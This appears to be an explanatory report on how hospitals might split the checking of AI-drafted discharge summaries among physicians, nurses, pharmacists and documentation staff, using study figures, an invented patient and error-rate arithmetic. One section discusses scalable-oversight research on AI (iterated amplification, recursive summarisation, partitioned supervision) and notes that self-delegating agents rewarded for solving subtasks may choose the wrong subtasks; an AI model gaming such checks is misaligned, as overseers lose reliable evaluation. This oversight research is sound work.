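# Dividing the Checking of AI-Written Clinical Summaries Among Nurses, Pharmacists and Less-Expert Reviewers

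## What does an AI-written clinical summary get wrong, and who checks it?

A clinical summary condenses a patient's record for the next clinician. The best-known kind is the discharge summary, which a hospital sends out when a patient leaves. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists its usual contents as patient details, diagnoses, an account of the stay, medications, allergies and test results. A discharge summary also sets out the follow-up. The account of the stay, called the hospital course, explains why the patient came in, what the team found and did, and how the patient responded. A handoff note is used for a shorter time. One clinician writes it for whoever takes over at the end of a shift or on another ward, and it covers the patient's present condition, unfinished tasks and what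 to watch for.

The readers of a discharge summary usually weren't present for the hospital stay. Silver, Goodman and colleagues, in *Optimizing Discharge Summaries*, name primary care clinicians and the clinicians of any later admission as its audience, and a reader short of time may read only the hospital course. Writing a summary takes a physician from 15 minutes to more than an hour, according to Spangler (2026), in *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better*. Conventional discharge reports often arrive late, leave things out or give the next clinician no workable plan, according to more than fifteen years of research cited in *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*.

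Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text, can draft these summaries. Hospital software gathers the patient's notes from the electronic record, puts them in date order and sends them to the model with a prompt that gives written instructions on format, audience and what to leave out. Some tools work in several passes. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes MedAgentBrief, which Stanford researchers built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It writes a first draft from the admission history, the physical examination and the latest note, then revises it against the other notes in order, cross-checks it and adds citations. The published *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary* opens with one sentence on who the patient is and why he came in, and has a control for showing the citations.

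The model can summarise only the information that the software sends it. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool in Groningen from Epic, a supplier of electronic record systems. Vital signs, laboratory results, imaging and flowsheets (the running charts where nurses enter much of what they observe) reached the model only if somebody had mentioned them in a note. In Carenzo and colleagues' study at Imperial College Healthcare in London, resident physicians agreed to exclude even some nursing notes, which they considered less informative. If a nurse charted a fall in oxygen overnight and nobody mentioned it in a note, such a model would never receive it, and a reviewer who compared the draft with the same selection of notes wouldn't notice that it was missing.

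### Kinds of error

Researchers mostly sort the errors in these drafts into inaccuracies, unsupported statements and omissions.

An inaccuracy is a statement that the record contradicts. If the discharge order is for 25 mg of a blood-pressure drug and the summary lists 50 mg, anyone with both documents open can see the mismatch.

An unsupported statement, often called a hallucination in the literature, has no basis in the source record. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, includes an example. The AI draft attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to "worsening control". The clinician rating the draft checked the record and found that the dose went up because the patient had tolerated 500 mg of metformin, and that the repeat blood test for diabetes control hadn't happened yet.

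An omission is clinically relevant information that is missing from the summary but is in the source record or known to the care team. For example, a chest scan for pneumonia might also show a small nodule, which leads the radiologist to advise another scan in six months. A discharge summary that covers only the pneumonia omits the nodule and the advised scan, even if every sentence in it is true.

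Missing reasoning is usually counted as an omission, though the summary does include the fact and leaves out only the explanation. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a case from the MedAgentBrief pilot. A draft recorded that a patient had stopped intravenous antibiotics and moved to oral ones. It didn't explain that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral antibiotics to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition, so a reader would naturally assume they were the rest of the treatment.

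Catching these errors takes different kinds of knowledge. To catch an inaccuracy, a reviewer needs to find the right page of the record. To call a statement unsupported, the reviewer has to search everywhere it might have come from. With an omission, there is no sentence to check, so the reviewer must already have some idea of what belongs in the summary. The antibiotic case, for example, needed a reviewer who would wonder why a patient with a completed course was still taking tablets.

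### How often drafts go wrong

Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, counted errors in narratives written by physicians and by AI. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a narrative from the notes of each of 100 hospital stays, lasting three to six days, at the University of California, San Francisco. They gave each one to attending physicians alongside the narrative that the patient's own physician had written, and the 22 reviewers didn't know which was which. Fourteen of the reviewers were hospitalists, physicians who specialise in hospital inpatients, and two of them checked each case for errors against the full set of notes. Eight reviewers met the study's criteria for retraining after the practice cases, which suggests that even specialists need practice at classifying such errors.

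The AI narratives averaged 2.91 errors each and the physicians' narratives 1.82. Omissions made up most of the gap (1.75 against 0.86), and inaccuracies were also more common in the AI narratives (0.93 against 0.65). Unsupported statements were about as common in the physicians' text (0.31) as in the AI's (0.23), but some of the physicians' may have been true and simply missing from the notes.

Reviewers also scored potential harm from 0 to 7. The average error scored about 1.35, whether the AI or a physician made it. Whole narratives scored 0.84 for the AI and 0.36 for the physicians, both below the score for passing distress or inconvenience. Eleven errors, six by the AI and five by physicians, reached a score of 4, which means potential for permanent harm. Ten of the eleven were omissions, which leave no sentence to check.

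GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and the study excluded long stays and large records. The Stanford pilot is more recent and took place during actual patient care. From August 1 to October 11, 2025, eleven physicians on a 24-bed unit received MedAgentBrief drafts by email every morning and could use or ignore them. According to Stanford University's report on the paper in *JAMA Network Open*, the physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries and noted omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and unsupported statements in 2%. They rated 88 of the unedited drafts as having no potential for harm. They rated one, the antibiotic case, as likely to cause moderate harm, though independent reviewers later judged that it posed no risk.

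These figures and the 2.91 errors per summary measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily show a large improvement. Williams and colleagues had two blinded readers work through the notes for each case. The Stanford figures are shares of summaries in which a busy physician noticed a problem and reported it. Physicians gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they left aside, so the figures miss most of the drafts that were bad enough to ignore. The pilot's reviewers did have the advantage of looking after the patients, and could notice gaps that nobody working from the notes alone would see. TechTarget quotes the paper on the pattern in the omissions they described: plans for stable chronic conditions, diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses, and details that the draft mentioned without enough emphasis.

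Newer models seem to omit less. Researchers at Stony Brook University tested GPT-5.2 on 60 internal medicine cases and published the results in October 2026. Spangler reports that physicians preferred the AI summary 95% of the time and found fewer clinically relevant omissions in it than in the human one, with no significant difference in estimated harm. The patients had stayed 7 to 21 days, and long stays give a human author the most to lose track of. Both kinds of summary still contained errors, according to HeadTopics' *AI Discharge Summaries Improve Accuracy And Clinician Satisfaction At Stony Brook* (2026). Spangler gives no per-summary count to compare with the San Francisco figures.

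A much larger comparison from five London sites supports the same conclusion with a weaker model. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that practising physicians checked 645 drafts by GPT-4o mini and 649 summaries by clinicians against the full records. The physicians gave 26.2% of the AI drafts a score of 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect data, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries.

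Other comparisons come out less kindly for the AI:

- In Groningen, both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 279 of 292 cases and the AI's in 249. Correctness was level, and the AI lost ground on completeness.
- Junior residents in Tokyo beat ChatGPT on quality, factuality and completeness when Karino, So and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT for the Summarization of Patient Medical Histories*, compared 68 discharge summaries from each.
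- In paediatric orthopaedics, *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* reports average ratings of 5.2 for human summaries and 4.5 for the AI's.
- For handoffs, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* has physicians' notes ahead on correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and on patient safety (4.50 against 4.06).

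These studies differ in their models, prompts, lengths of stay and the quality of the human summaries used for comparison, so an overall error rate for "AI summaries" would mean very little.

Knowing where errors occur is more useful for planning a check than knowing how many there are. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. A third were free of error, 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% contained unsupported statements and 47% left out something relevant. Inaccuracies and unsupported statements were most common in the plan, and omissions in the physical examination and the history of the complaint. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, fifteen surgeons made 150 assessments, 35 of which gave one of the two lowest scores for correctness. The study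 initially attributed 26 of those 35 to wrong dates, counted in days since the operation. A reviewer who isn't a surgeon can check such dates against the operation note.

### One signature

One physician usually reads the draft, edits it and signs it, a practice that predates the software. Groningen's live version of the Epic tool works this way, and clinicians must review and edit what the model produces. Carenzo and colleagues point out that a single clinician often compiles the discharge summary even though a whole team delivered the care, so no one person can easily see every relevant event and decision. Their main test of a draft was whether a resident physician would be willing to sign it. For nine held-out cases, the answer was yes for three, yes with minor changes for five and no for one.

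A physician can also sign a summary without knowing the patient well. April Liang, a Stanford hospitalist who co-wrote the MedAgentBrief paper, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients whom she first met shortly before discharge. One draft mentioned an anaemia that wasn't central to the stay but that the primary care team needed to know about. That is useful, but it also means she was partly learning the case from the draft she was checking.

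A recent trial in a paediatric emergency department measured which errors clinicians catch before signing AI-drafted documents. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial from a preprint. A language model drafted documents for 58 children in the analysis, and a clinician then reviewed them. The clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions but caught 6 of the 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations in the same documents. Their sensitivity, the share of real errors that a reviewer finds, was 82% for the additions and 27% for the abbreviations. The numbers are small and come from one hospital, and no discrepancy in the final physician-facing records counted as seriously consequential. Still, the gap is wide, and a hospital that tracked only editing would miss it, since the clinicians changed 48 of the 58 drafts.

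The same caution applies to *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. Physicians revised hospital courses to meet a quality standard, changing on average 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the text written by other physicians. They may have edited the AI drafts less because those drafts were better, or because the prose was smoother and had fewer places where a reader would stop. The AI drafts did contain more unsupported statements.

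Other people in the hospital know parts of the record better than the signer does. Physicians are trained to diagnose, choose between treatments and explain why a plan changed, so they are best placed to judge the hospital course as a whole. Nurses see far more of the patient, and their training covers observation, wounds, lines and drains, pain, mobility, and what a patient and family can manage at home. Pharmacists know doses, interactions and which drugs need adjusting when the kidneys fail. They often do medication reconciliation, comparing a patient's medication lists across a change of care and resolving every unexplained difference. Pharmacy technicians have shorter training, focused on supplying medicines accurately. Many also collect medication histories from patients, packets and pharmacy records, but they don't decide whether a drug is the right one. Documentation staff, such as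 medical coders, scribes and the specialists who review records for completeness, know the terminology and where entries belong in the record. Some trained as nurses first, but judging treatment isn't part of their job.

In the earlier antibiotic case, a documentation specialist could have confirmed the switch from drip to tablets and would have passed the sentence because it was accurate, though incomplete. A pharmacist looking at nine days of completed doses might well have asked what the tablets were for, which the prescribing physician already knew.

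Dividing the check this way would be task decomposition, which means splitting a judgement too hard or too long for one person into smaller ones and combining the answers. A hospital might also give AI assistance to a less-expert reviewer, someone with less training in the content than the specialist who would normally judge it. AI safety researchers study this in sandwiching experiments, which test whether non-experts with AI help can reach the same judgements as experts. The experimenters keep the experts out of the process and use them only to score it. Both ideas bear on whether several narrower reviewers can replace one broad reviewer, or at least catch enough of what that reviewer misses to be worth their time.

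## How can the checking be divided among reviewers?

A hospital that wants several reviewers with a narrower focus can give each of them sections of the summary, single statements, questions from a checklist, or stages of the review. This choice matters because even a skilled reviewer can only notice errors in the material they receive.

One case makes the options easier to compare. Mrs Hale, an invented patient, is 78 and lives alone. She was admitted to hospital with heart failure (her heart was pumping too weakly to keep fluid out of her lungs and legs) and went home eight days later. The model's draft summary has ten statements, and the table shows each one assigned to the reviewer whose work is most closely related to it.

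| | Statement in the draft | Reviewer | What the reviewer compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She came in on 3 March with breathlessness and swollen legs. | Documentation specialist | Admission note |
| 2 | Atrial fibrillation, a new irregular heart rhythm, set off the heart failure. | Physician | Heart tracings, scans and the course of her symptoms |
| 3 | She lost 6 kg of fluid in five days on intravenous furosemide. | Nurse | Daily weights and fluid chart |
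| 4 | Her furosemide tablets go up from 40 mg once a day to 40 mg twice a day. | Pharmacist | Home medication list and discharge orders |
| 5 | She starts apixaban, 5 mg twice a day, to prevent a stroke. | Pharmacist | Discharge orders, weight and kidney function |
| 6 | She should stop taking ibuprofen. | Pharmacist | Home medication list and progress notes |
| 7 | She walks 20 metres with a frame and can't manage stairs alone. | Nurse | Mobility notes |
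| 8 | A pressure sore on her left heel needs a new dressing every three days. | Nurse | Wound chart |
| 9 | She sees a cardiologist on 24 March. | Documentation specialist | Appointment system |
| 10 | The result of a thyroid test is still pending. | No clear owner | Laboratory system |

A documentation specialist could confirm within a minute that statement 10 is true. But an overactive thyroid can cause atrial fibrillation, so someone has to read the thyroid result once Mrs Hale is at home, and the draft doesn't name that person. The pharmacist has no drug to check here, and the nurse who took the blood has gone off shift. The physician who ordered the test is the obvious person to ask, but under this split the physician receives only statement 2. A simple rule would fix this, such as giving the discharging physician any statement not assigned to someone else, provided that someone writes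 the rule before the drafts start arriving.

The draft summary also omits advice that a nurse recorded in the teaching notes, so the table has no row for it. The nurse taught Mrs Hale to weigh herself every morning and to ring the clinic if she gained 2 kg in three days, an early sign that fluid is building up again.

### By section

Role-based review usually divides a summary by section, so that each reviewer verifies only the part that falls within their profession. The pharmacist checks the medications, the nurse checks the nursing needs, the physician checks the diagnostic narrative, and whoever arranges follow-up checks that section. Each reviewer sees one section of the draft with the matching part of the record, and checks whether the section is right and whether anything is missing. The draft is ready once every reviewer has passed or corrected their section.

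A reviewer who checks a whole section can notice when something is missing from it. The pharmacist, comparing statements 4, 5 and 6 with the home medication list, would see that a cholesterol tablet had been left out. The nurse would probably notice that the weighing advice was missing, especially if she had given it herself.

Summaries can't be divided neatly by profession, though. Statement 3 combines a drug, a weight that nurses charted and a physician's judgement that the treatment worked. Follow-up is even harder to divide because it can include appointments, dressings, blood tests for a new drug and results that haven't come back. Somebody has to decide who checks each of these items, and two reviewers may each assume that the other is doing it.

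We can also learn very little about the whole from one specialist's answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) worked out how much one answer reveals when a multiple-choice question is too broad for any single expert. They send each question to a randomly chosen specialist, who judges only whether the one option they are responsible for is right. For example, a cardiologist can rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have, which leaves three possible answers to a four-option question.

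Such answers become useful in bulk. Suppose that each question has K options, and that q is the share of the "no" questions on which an AI system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. An unbiased estimate of the system's accuracy, A, is then:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If there are four options and the system avoided the one marked wrong 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. At that accuracy, it takes nearly four "no" answers to match the precision gained from one fully correct answer. A hospital could use this method to track the average quality of its drafts, but not to confirm that a particular draft is correct. If a pharmacist approves three of the statements in Mrs Hale's draft, the other seven still need checking.

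### By single claim

A claim-by-claim review breaks the summary into statements small enough to be either true or false. Statement 5 would become three claims: apixaban is new, the dose is 5 mg twice a day, and its purpose is to prevent a stroke. The reviewer sees one claim with the record and decides whether the record supports it.

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared judging a summary clause by clause with rating it as a whole. Under each method, three reviewers judged each of 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles for faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what the summary states. The spread between reviewers of the same summary averaged 14.0 points out of 100 when they rated the whole and 7.8 when they judged it clause by clause. Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, but a hospital wants results that depend less on who is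 on duty.

Checking smaller pieces didn't save reviewers much reading. Almost all of those Krishna and colleagues questioned said they had to read the entire source first. Software that highlighted the likely source passages hardly helped either. In a separate test with planted errors, reviewers were 93% accurate and took a median of 41 seconds per clause without highlights, compared with 92% and 48 seconds with them.

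The highlights did save time on the first five clauses of a summary, cutting the median time per clause from 116 seconds to 85. Krishna and colleagues think that reviewers needed the highlights less as they got to know the source. Dividing the claims among more reviewers means more people have to learn the same patient's record from the beginning. A nurse who checks three claims and a pharmacist who checks another three both stop while they are still slow.

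The hospital then has to combine the answers. Krishna and colleagues averaged them, giving every clause the same weight, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If nine of Mrs Hale's ten statements are right, her summary scores 90% whether the wrong one is an appointment date or the dose of a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Under a stricter rule, the hospital would hold the draft back until every statement had passed.

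In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) had a language model split a summary of academic papers into claims and estimate the probability that the source supports each one. They multiplied these probabilities to get the probability that the whole summary is correct. If ten claims are each 95% likely to be right, the summary has only about a 60% chance of being entirely right. Software can also do part of this checking for clinical text. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares model-written text with electronic health records. When George and Stuhlmüller instead gave claims to contractors without specialist knowledge, agreement between the contractors on unsupported claims was only 38%, so even a short claim can need an expert.

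This division has no natural place for omissions. Nobody receives a claim about Mrs Hale's morning weighing, because the draft doesn't make one.

### By checklist item

Somebody writes the checklist questions before the summary exists. The reviewer then looks for an answer to each one in the summary, so missing information shows up as a "no".

Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026), in *CareTransition-Audit*, built a checklist of 46 questions from DISCHARGED, a published mnemonic for writing discharge summaries. The mnemonic's ten components range from demographics and important alerts, such as allergies, to medication changes and follow-up. The permitted answers are "Yes", "No", "Unclear" for information that is partial or too vague, and "N/A" for questions that don't apply. For example, if a patient has no allergies, the answer to whether the summary describes the allergic reactions is "N/A".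 The first version had 34 questions, but reviewers found it hard to label the ones that covered several things at once, so Dasula and colleagues split them up.

Three of the questions show how the checklist would work on Mrs Hale's draft:

- One is whether there are clear instructions on which pending results someone needs to review after discharge. Statement 10 mentions a result and gives no instruction, so the answer is "No" or at best "Unclear". The item without an owner has come to light.
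- Another concerns how well the patient functioned before coming into hospital. Statement 7 covers only how she walks now, so the draft fails here too.
- A third is whether the summary includes follow-up instructions or appointments. The cardiology appointment is enough for a "Yes", and the weighing advice stays missing.

Dasula and colleagues don't assign the questions to professions, but a hospital could. About ten questions concern medications and allergies and would suit a pharmacist. About a dozen cover identity, dates, names and contact details, which documentation staff can check. A physician could take the eight on diagnosis and hospital course, and a nurse could take those on function, living situation and condition at discharge. It isn't obvious who should take the single question on goals of care, which covers the patient's wishes about resuscitation and other treatment. A physician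 and a nurse might each expect the other to check it.

The main weakness is that the reviewer looks only at the summary. If the draft gave Mrs Hale 50 mg of apixaban instead of 5 mg, the reviewer would still answer "Yes" to the question of whether the medication list includes doses. Dasula and colleagues state that their checklist measures completeness, and that a summary could satisfy every item while misrepresenting what happened to the patient. To check correctness as well, a hospital would have to add a second question to each item, on whether the summary matches the patient's record.

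To test the 46 questions in practice, one clinician applied them to 50 existing discharge summaries from a hospital database, none of them AI drafts. On average, the summaries contained 79.0% of the information covered by the questions. Eleven language models then answered the same questions, and the best reached a kappa of about 0.5 for agreement with the clinician, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Every model rated the summaries as less complete than the clinician did, so a hospital using one could expect more false alarms than missed gaps. Some of the disagreement may come from the habits of the one clinician who did the labelling.

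The "Unclear" answers are the most relevant to dividing the work. The clinician gave only 38 in 2,300 answers, and 11 of those concerned the patient's function before admission. On those 38 items, Gemini 3 Flash answered "Yes" 20 times and "No" 17 times, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Yes" 15 times and "No" 20 times. Neither model was much use where the text was ambiguous. A nurse could often settle questions about earlier function by asking the patient, which a model with only the text can't do.

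### By stage

In a staged review, two people check the same content one after the other. The first sees the draft and the record and marks anything that might be wrong. The second, usually a physician, sees the marked items and makes the final decision on whether each is an error and what the summary should say instead. Dasula and colleagues recommend their checklist for the first stage, as a "first-pass filter" before a clinician's review.

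Staging saves the physician time, but the physician can't catch an error that the first reviewer didn't mark. Suppose statement 2 came from a first-day note, and a cardiologist later decided that the heart failure had a different cause. A documentation specialist who looked for atrial fibrillation in the record would find it and pass the statement.

Suppose the first reviewer marks 70% of the errors, and the physician, who checks only the marked statements, correctly upholds 90% of those marks. Together they catch 63% of the errors and miss 37%. If both had read the whole draft separately, with the same two rates, they would have missed only 3% (30% × 10%). A hospital can recover some of the difference by telling the first reviewer to mark anything even slightly doubtful, or by giving the physician a random sample of unmarked statements, but both options give the physician more to read. Trials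 are needed to measure how many errors a first reviewer without specialist training would catch.

### The same idea in AI safety

AI safety researchers took up task decomposition as a way to train models on work that no person can easily judge. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that aim to help people evaluate AI output they couldn't reliably evaluate unaided.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method called iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, several copies of an AI model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The researchers train the model to produce the combined answer directly. The person then uses the improved model to help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

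The paper's example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. One copy might compare how useful the designs are, another their costs and a third their risks. Each comparison splits again, so usefulness becomes questions about particular routes and groups of passengers. The person still has to decide how much each consideration counts, which the paper describes as partly a value judgement. Whoever signs the combined summary in the hospital has to make a similar decision.

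The experiments were much simpler than the example. The researchers tested five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't show whether people can split up real-world tasks successfully.

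OpenAI tried the idea on real text three years later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) wanted people to train a model to summarise whole novels without reading them. Models could then take in only a few pages at once, so the researchers cut each book into about 200 passages and had the model summarise each one. They joined 10 to 13 of these summaries together, had the model summarise the result, and repeated this until one summary remained. People judged each summary only against the passage or joined summaries it was based on. Reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over fifty times as long as one of these small tasks.

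In the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full. They scored just over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, but on average its summaries scored well below the human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than any of the separate steps, because mistakes at each level carried into the levels above.

In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model wrote that he wanted to marry her. The rest of the chapter shows that he was asking for a dance. A reviewer who saw only that passage could reasonably have approved the summary. Wu and colleagues also point out that a detail may become important only later in a book, and that a theme may build from hints too small to appear in any one summary. They wanted reviewers to be able to consult the original text when something looked confusing, but decided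 against it because of the models' limited memory and the added complexity. Hospitals face the same choice when they decide whether to give a reviewer the full record or only the notes behind one section.

The book project is now mainly of historical interest, and later researchers have looked more closely at how to choose the parts and put them back together. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that existing methods assume that a single person can judge each part clearly and correctly, and that combining the answers is straightforward. They write about AI systems that carry out safety research, where ten separate findings might all depend on the same mistaken premise. Each finding could look sound by itself, and together they would give far too much confidence. In Mrs Hale's case, one misread heart tracing could have led to both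 the diagnosis and the apixaban, and both would match the record.

Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting the checking is worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, which is a good test for a hospital to apply. Comparing a dose with an order is easier than judging an entire summary. But the physician's part, judging the diagnostic narrative, may be nearly as hard as the whole task, even when others check the information on drugs and wounds.

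The checking can also be divided into the wrong parts. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) covers AI agents that split up a task and delegate the pieces to copies of themselves. It points out that rewarding the copies for solving their pieces doesn't show whether those were the right pieces to create. A hospital that counted completed checks would have the same problem. Mrs Hale's reviewers could finish all nine checks even if nobody had been assigned to read her thyroid result.

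To treat the combined result of any of these divisions as a full check, a hospital must assume that if the parts cover the whole summary and reviewers check each part correctly, they have checked the whole. Christiano and colleagues could rely on a weaker assumption. They only needed the copies working together to do better than one copy alone, even by 10%, because a slightly better answer is enough to train the next model. A hospital needs the stronger assumption because it sends out the summary for a patient who is leaving that day. In Mrs Hale's case, the parts don't cover the thyroid result or the weighing advice. Some errors also lie in how two parts fit together, even though each part is correct.

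### How many errors get through

A short calculation shows what a gap in coverage costs. For each type of error, take the number expected in a draft and multiply it by the miss rate of every reviewer who checks for that type. Then add up the types:

Errors left = sum over types of (expected errors × product of the reviewers' miss rates)

A reviewer's miss rate is 1 minus their sensitivity, so a reviewer who finds 90% of medication errors has a miss rate of 0.1 for those errors. A reviewer who doesn't check for a type of error has a miss rate of 1 for it and doesn't reduce the number missed.

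Multiplying the rates assumes that reviewers miss errors independently, so that the pharmacist is no more likely than usual to miss an error that the physician missed. George and Stuhlmüller made a similar assumption about their claims "for simplicity". Real reviewers may well overlook the same errors, and then more errors would get through than the formula predicts.

The numbers in the next table are invented. The table assumes that a draft contains, on average, 1.2 medication errors, 0.8 nursing errors and 1.0 reasoning errors. The total of 3.0 is close to the 2.91 that Williams and colleagues counted in GPT-4 Turbo's narratives, but the split between types is made up.

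| Who checks | Medication errors left | Nursing errors left | Reasoning errors left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| One physician, who finds 60% of each type | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| A pharmacist (90% of medication errors) and a nurse (80% of nursing errors) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| The same two, and the physician for reasoning only | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
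| The same two, and the physician for everything | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The pharmacist and the nurse are each much better than the physician in their own fields, but together they leave slightly more errors than the physician alone because neither checks the reasoning. Even if both were perfect in their fields, 1.00 error would remain. Adding the physician to check only the reasoning reduces the total from 1.28 to 0.68. Having the physician also recheck the medications and nursing content removes only another 0.17, so a hospital with little physician time would do best to spend it on the reasoning.

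That conclusion depends on how good the specialists are. If the pharmacist found only 60% of the medication errors, the three-way split would leave 1.04 errors, not much better than the physician's 1.20, and would take three people's time. But a physician who no longer had to check doses and dressings might find more of the reasoning errors. If the physician found 75% of them instead of 60%, the total number of errors left would fall from 0.68 to 0.53.

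The formula also counts every error equally, however harmful it could be. A hospital can correct for this by giving each type of error a weight. With equal weights, the physician alone does about as well as the pharmacist and nurse together. If a reasoning error were three times as harmful as the others, the physician would do clearly better, leaving a weighted total of 2.00 compared with 3.28 for the other two.

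The formula also assumes that someone corrects every error a reviewer finds and that nobody adds a new one while editing. It covers only the types of error that the hospital has listed. A pending result that nobody has been assigned to read, like Mrs Hale's thyroid test, fits none of the three types here, so the error would stay in the summary but not be counted in the total.

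## How well do pharmacists check the medication list?

Medication lists in discharge summaries are far more accurate when pharmacists write them. There is less evidence on how many errors pharmacists catch in a list that somebody else wrote, and nobody seems to have measured how many they catch in one written by a language model.

### From the home list to the summary

Medication reconciliation at discharge has five steps. Most of them involve making a comparison, which anyone with the right documents could do, and judging what it means.

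| Step | What the pharmacist compares | What the pharmacist has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish the pre-admission list | Dispensing records, past prescriptions and the patient's own account | Which source to believe when they disagree |
| 2. Follow each drug through the inpatient orders | Home list and hospital drug chart | Whether a missing drug was stopped, paused or forgotten |
| 3. Check the discharge prescriptions | Prescriptions and both earlier lists | Whether each drug and dose still suits the patient, and whether a paused drug should restart |
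| 4. Check the summary's list | Summary and final prescriptions | Very little |
| 5. Check the reason for each start, stop and change | Summary and clinical notes | Whether the reason makes sense, and whom to ask if there isn't one |

Mrs Hale's daily dose of furosemide, for example, doubled between her home list and her discharge prescription, with intravenous treatment in between. Anyone can see that the three entries differ, but it takes training to know that they should, and that someone should monitor her kidney function on the higher dose.

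No single source contains the whole first list. In *Medication Discrepancies in Discharge Summaries and Associated Risk Factors for Elderly Patients*, pharmacists compiled it from earlier prescriptions, hospital records and a dispensing service that packs tablets by time of day. Software now does some of this collecting. Pharmacy Times' *Just Culture Meets AI* describes a tool at Carle Health in Illinois that fetches histories from community pharmacies and enters them in the record. A dispensing history would show that Mrs Hale collected her cholesterol tablets but not whether she took them, and it would miss any ibuprofen she bought at a supermarket. Somebody, often a pharmacy technician, therefore still has to ask her what she takes.

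At Austin Health in Melbourne, many errors got in at the seemingly clerical fourth step. *Pharmacist–Physician Collaboration to Improve the Accuracy of Medication Information* (Elliott, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes how. A physician, usually a junior one, wrote the discharge prescription in the electronic system and printed it. A pharmacist compared the printout with the inpatient drug record and the home list, agreed corrections with the physician, and could write many of them on the printout. The physician then had to repeat each correction in the electronic record, but the hospital had no way of checking that this happened. The summary took its list from the electronic record, sometimes before the pharmacist had seen the prescription. The family doctor could therefore receive an uncorrected list even when the patient left with the right tablets.

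Elliott and colleagues audited 93 of these summaries from 2014. Forty (43%) had at least one clinically significant discrepancy in the medication list, although a pharmacist had reconciled the prescription for each of those patients.

### The Alfred Hospital trial

The best evidence that pharmacists can fix this comes from another Melbourne hospital, the Alfred. *Reducing medication errors in hospital discharge summaries* (Tong, Roman and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial that randomised the four subunits of the hospital's general medical unit. In two subunits, pharmacists completed the medication section of each discharge summary. They listed all the patient's drugs, gave the reason for each new one, explained what had been stopped or changed, and recorded known adverse reactions. In the other two, medical officers wrote the whole summary as usual.

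The trial covered 832 patients discharged between 8 am and 5 pm from March to July 2015. An independent assessor looked for omitted drugs, wrong doses or frequencies, wrong or unnecessary drugs and wrong routes. Two physicians and a senior pharmacist then rated the risk of each error without knowing who had written the summary.

| | Physicians wrote the medication section | Pharmacists wrote it |
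|---|---|---|
| Patients | 431 | 401 |
| Summaries with at least one error | 265 (61.5%) | 60 (15%) |
| Summaries with five or more errors | 57 (13.2%) | 4 (1%) |
| Summaries with a high- or extreme-risk error | 48 (11.1%) | 6 (1.5%) |
| Omitted drugs | 547 | 71 |
| Wrong frequencies | 211 | 13 |
| Wrong doses | 65 | 9 |
| Wrong or unnecessary drugs | 75 | 3 |

The share of summaries with any error was 46.5 percentage points lower when pharmacists wrote the section, and the share with a high- or extreme-risk error was 9.6 points lower. At that rate, pharmacists would need to write the section for about ten patients to prevent one summary with a high- or extreme-risk error. One medication list in the trial still showed warfarin, a blood thinner, as current after the hospital had stopped it in a patient who kept falling. Another included oxycodone as a new medication for a patient with anxiety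 and alcohol misuse, although opioids were meant only for the hospital stay.

A few very bad summaries account for much of the difference. The 57 physician-written summaries with five or more errors contained 493 of the 898 errors in physician-written summaries, an average of nearly nine each, so some physicians probably left out most of the list. Software that copied in the final prescriptions might prevent many of those omissions without a pharmacist. But Tong and colleagues point out that a list generated by a prescribing system lacks much of what the next clinician needs to know.

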